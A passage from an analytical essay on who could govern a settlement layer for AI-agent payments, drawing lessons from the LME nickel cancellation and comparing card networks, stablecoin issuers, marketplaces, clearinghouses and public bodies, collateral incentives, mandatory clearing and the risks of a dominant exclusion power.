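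The High Court ruled against both firms in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024. According to the appeal judgment, quoted in City A.M.'s *Elliott’s appeal over London Metal Exchange nickel shutdown dismissed* (2024), the law required the LME to have the power to cancel trades after an extreme price movement. Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide* explains that the appeal court accepted that the trades were Elliott's property. But Elliott had held them subject to that power, so the LME had not infringed its rights.

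Elliott had to rely on human rights law because the LME has statutory immunity from most other damages claims over its regulatory work, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal rejects $12 billion challenge to London Metal Exchange* (2024).

In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9.2 million for poor controls, not for the cancellation, in its first enforcement action against a recognised exchange. It found that the LME had no reliable record of its changes to the price limits, and had taken more than two months to disclose that staff had switched them off. The FCA did not suggest that the LME had meant to mislead it.

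The LME now limits daily price moves to 15%, according to Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025). A 15% limit would have kept Tuesday's price below about $58,000. The LME pointed out that the FCA had not found that its earlier price limits could have prevented the disorder. That is a fair point, since a limit does not help a trader who owes more than he can pay, but it slows the growth of margin calls and might have given the LME time to consider measures other than cancelling the trades.

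The LME had a regulator, two boards, committees for emergencies and defaults, and courts to answer to. None of them acted in time to stop the price from doubling overnight, and the review of the LME's response took three years. Any firm that governed a settlement layer for AI agents would begin with much less supervision.

### Candidates for an agent settlement layer

Several existing institutions could take the role, or operators could set up a new one. The table compares their powers and conflicts of interest.

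| Candidate | What it can freeze today | Who could overrule it | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card network | New payments on its own cards | Courts and payment regulators | Earns fees from payments that go through |
| Stablecoin issuer | Its own tokens in any wallet | Courts and its regulator | Earns more when more of its tokens are in use |
| Body that maintains a payment protocol | Nothing | Developers, by using another version | Its backers sell products that use the protocol |
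| Marketplace | Escrow and accounts on its own platform | Mainly courts | Earns fees on jobs and may run competing agents |
| Clearinghouse owned by operators | Nothing, since none exists | Its supervisor, if the law provided one | Members would judge their competitors |
| Public body | Accounts at firms it supervises, within its legal powers | Courts and legislators | Political pressure |

Card networks are the closest thing to a working settlement layer. Mastercard can already refuse an agent's payment if it breaks a spending limit, and cardholders can dispute payments afterwards. But the dispute procedure deals with merchants' failures, so it does not suit a case like the wrong charger, where the agent was at fault. Payment providers also penalise merchants with too many disputes, as de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan point out. A network would therefore need another way to make the agent's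 operator pay.

A stablecoin issuer has the widest reach. Circle can block a wallet from moving USDC, and almost all x402 payments by value are in USDC, so Circle could freeze nearly any agent that pays this way. It could even freeze a payment after it reaches the seller, but this would also freeze everything else in the seller's wallet. If a marketplace keeps the money for all its jobs in one escrow contract, as Virtuals does for x402 payments, blocking the contract would freeze every client's money. Circle has no record of what the agent agreed to do, so it could not tell a default from an ordinary purchase.

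Marketplaces know the most about each job because they see the agreement, the delivery and the evaluator's verdict. They also hold the escrow, but they can't see or control what happens outside their own platform.

Some participants in the Clifford Chance roundtable of June 2026 said merchants could also become gatekeepers. A large shop can refuse agents it does not trust, which is a form of private governance backed by considerable market power. The participants compared this with Apple, whose Siri is the only assistant that works fully across its devices. They also doubted that an agent from a large technology platform would put its user's interests first. The same doubt applies to a platform that could freeze rival agents.

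Protocol maintainers have the least direct power. The FIDO Alliance, which took over AP2 from Google, can decide what counts as a valid mandate, but it does not hold any funds. A protocol body could still make freezing possible, for example by requiring every escrow to name a replacement evaluator. ERC-8183 does not require this.

The members of an operator-owned clearinghouse would have the same reason as clearing members to control each other's risk, but a few large operators could also set collateral so high that firms like Juniper could never join. The SEC's rule addresses this by requiring clearinghouses to offer fair and reasonable terms to firms that are not dealers and to set capital requirements in proportion to the risk each member brings. Nobody could apply a similar rule to agent operators yet, because nobody can measure their risk well.

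A public body would have no fees to protect, but it would need powers that no legislature has given it. Roundtable participants reported signals from the UK Treasury that its forthcoming payments legislation would cover agents, and they expected guidance from the FCA. Any such law will apply in only one country, but an agent can buy from a server anywhere. Some participants expected national "walled gardens" instead of a common system.

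Participants thought regulated firms, such as payment networks, wallet providers and crypto companies, were best placed to build trusted services in the near term. They also warned that if the market settles on a few providers, the cost of switching could weaken competition. These are not regulators' views, but the table supports them, since a card network or a marketplace can already refuse some payments and is subject to existing courts. No candidate has both Circle's reach and a marketplace's knowledge of the job.

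### Separating the decision from the money

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan's RAILS proposal would divide a clearinghouse's work in two. RAILS would decide whether an agent had failed, how much collateral to require and how much of it to take. Card networks, escrow contracts and other institutions would hold the money, carry out those decisions and arrange any shared fund. One decision-maker could then serve several of these institutions without needing much capital.

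According to the specification, RAILS so far offers only its reliability score and its decisions on individual jobs. The rules for margin and for taking collateral are written but have yet to be tested at scale.

The separation makes sense for verdicts. An underwriter that decides its own claims has a reason to reject them. In the currency exchange that Hua and colleagues describe, paying Andy cost the underwriter $8.80. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan make a similar point about the evaluators on Virtuals, who earn fees as participants in the market. Judges have no money at stake in the cases they hear, which most people regard as a strength of courts.

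Evolutionairy AI, however, would not be as neutral as a court. RAILS can use the company's score as one of its checks, and the company's public ratings of AI models can affect how much each AI verifier's vote counts. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan leave open who registers verifiers and who can challenge a decision after the appeal window closes. Until someone else takes on these tasks, whoever runs the system effectively chooses the verifiers.

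Setting collateral is different from reaching a verdict, because the party that sets it too low should feel the loss. Suppose a decider earns $1 from each $500 job, and 2% of jobs fail and lose the full amount. Operators prefer low collateral, so the decider attracts more jobs by asking for less:

| Collateral per job | Jobs per month | Decider's fees | Losses beyond the collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
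| $100 | 10,000 | $10,000 | $80,000 |
| $400 | 6,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |

With no capital at stake, the decider earns $4,000 more by choosing the lower collateral, while clients or their insurers lose an extra $68,000. If it had to pay a tenth of the uncovered losses, it would keep $2,000 at the lower level and $4,800 at the higher one, so it would choose the higher level, $400. The same argument supports putting a clearinghouse's own capital into the default waterfall, and it has the same limits there.

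The nickel case shows the opposite danger, of too little separation between an exchange and its clearinghouse. The LME and LME Clear are separate companies with separate boards, but they shared a chief operating officer, a chief risk officer and several board members. When the exchange cancelled the trades, it also spared the clearinghouse a wave of defaults. A court found the decision lawful, but the decision would have been easier to trust if people with no connection to the clearinghouse had made it.

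A better division than the one in RAILS would therefore have people with no money at stake decide verdicts, and let the institution that pays when collateral runs out set the amount required. RAILS could recommend an amount, and the card network or insurer could ask for more. Both sides would need to agree beforehand on how quickly the holder of the money must act on a verdict. If a network insisted on its own review first, Larch's agent could keep spending during that review.

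### Mandatory clearing and cheaper rivals

An institution that pays for failures still has to compete for customers. Suppose an operator has $100,000 of jobs open, and one settlement rail requires 20% collateral while another requires 5%. If the operator borrows at 12% a year, the collateral costs $2,400 a year on the first rail and $600 on the second. Moving to the second saves the operator $1,800 a year but leaves its clients with $15,000 less collateral to claim against if the jobs fail.

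Clients who knew that one settlement rail offered less protection than another could refuse to use it or ask for a lower price. But a person who tells an assistant to book a trip will probably never see which rail it uses. Unless the rail or an insurer covers the loss, the rail with the weakest protection can outcompete the others.

Governments dealt with a related problem in derivatives by making clearing mandatory. After the 2009 G20 agreement, banks could no longer avoid posting margin at clearinghouses by keeping standardised swaps out of them. The SEC has since extended mandatory clearing to trades in US government bonds, and its rule shows how precisely a mandate has to be written. The rule covers certain loans secured by Treasury bonds, purchases and sales between a clearinghouse member and a registered dealer, and trades in which a member stands between buyers and sellers on a trading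 platform. It excludes trades with central banks, foreign governments and private individuals, and exempts some loans between affiliated firms.

A mandate for AI agents would be much harder to write. A Treasury bond is easy to identify, but an x402 payment looks like any other authorised USDC transfer, and the roundtable could not agree on what an agent is. The benefit would also be smaller. Clearing swaps lets thousands of offsetting trades cancel, but jobs such as a poster and a hotel booking do not offset each other. Many jobs need no clearing. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan accept that clearing adds little when a client can test the work cheaply, and that a $5 job cannot justify an elaborate check.

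Enforcement is another weakness. Participants at the roundtable worried that regulators can reach only financial firms, so the burden would fall on those firms while protocols and technology companies stayed unregulated. If a mandate made card payments more expensive but did not cover x402, agents would have a reason to move to the rail that is hardest to freeze.

A more practical rule would set minimum protections for every regulated rail without requiring a central body. For example, payments above a certain size could require escrow, or collateral in proportion to the money an agent can pay out directly. Jobs that a client can check immediately could be exempt. Clearinghouses already compete under a similar rule, since the SEC requires all of them to meet the 99% standard for margin. A minimum for agents would have to be cruder until there is a record of their failures.

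The operator is probably the best party to regulate. Some roundtable participants thought UK law already has a suitable category for this, covering firms that start payments on a customer's behalf. The agent's operator would have to be such a firm or work through one. A rule that applies to the operator would hold whichever payment rail the agent used, but it would not reach operators who stay anonymous or work from abroad.

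### A body that can exclude anyone

One settlement layer could become dominant even without a mandate, because sellers prefer the system with the most buyers and operators would rather post collateral once than with several systems. A dominant layer could monitor all of an operator's payments and freeze them at once. This would make it more effective against a defaulting agent, but it would also make its mistakes more harmful.

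If 10,000 operators depended on one layer that wrongly expelled 0.5% of them each year, 50 sound firms a year would lose all their business with agents. If each firm's business were spread across several independent layers, a firm expelled from one would lose only part of it. Elliott and Jane Street had courts to turn to and could afford lawyers, but a small operator might go bankrupt before its first hearing.

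Legislators may also protect a dominant layer from lawsuits, as they have protected the LME. This protection is useful because staff who fear being sued may wait too long to declare a default. But a wrongly expelled operator could then win its case and still recover none of its lost income. A protected layer should at least publish its reasons and give members a quick appeal to someone outside the company. Temporary freezes should expire unless an independent person renews them.

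A dominant layer would also be hard to close. The LME's nickel market stayed shut for eight days in March 2022, and a settlement layer closed for that long would hold up every job waiting for payment. A government would be tempted to rescue it, and owners who expected a rescue would have less reason to be careful. In the United States, a council of regulators can designate a clearinghouse as systemically important, which brings stricter requirements. The traceable spending of AI agents is far too small to justify such a designation today, but rules written after a layer becomes indispensable would come too late to shape its design.

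Competing layers reduce this danger, since agents could move to another if one failed. But a defaulter such as Larch could also be expelled from one layer and join another the same afternoon, so the layers would have good reason to share lists of defaulters. A shared list would then recreate the single body that can exclude anyone, and an operator wrongly listed would be shut out of every layer that used it.

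The layers could limit this by sharing only unpaid debts, such as the $1,300 that Larch still owes after its default. Larch could clear its record by paying or by winning a dispute over the sum. Each layer would still assess separately whether Larch's agent is safe to admit.
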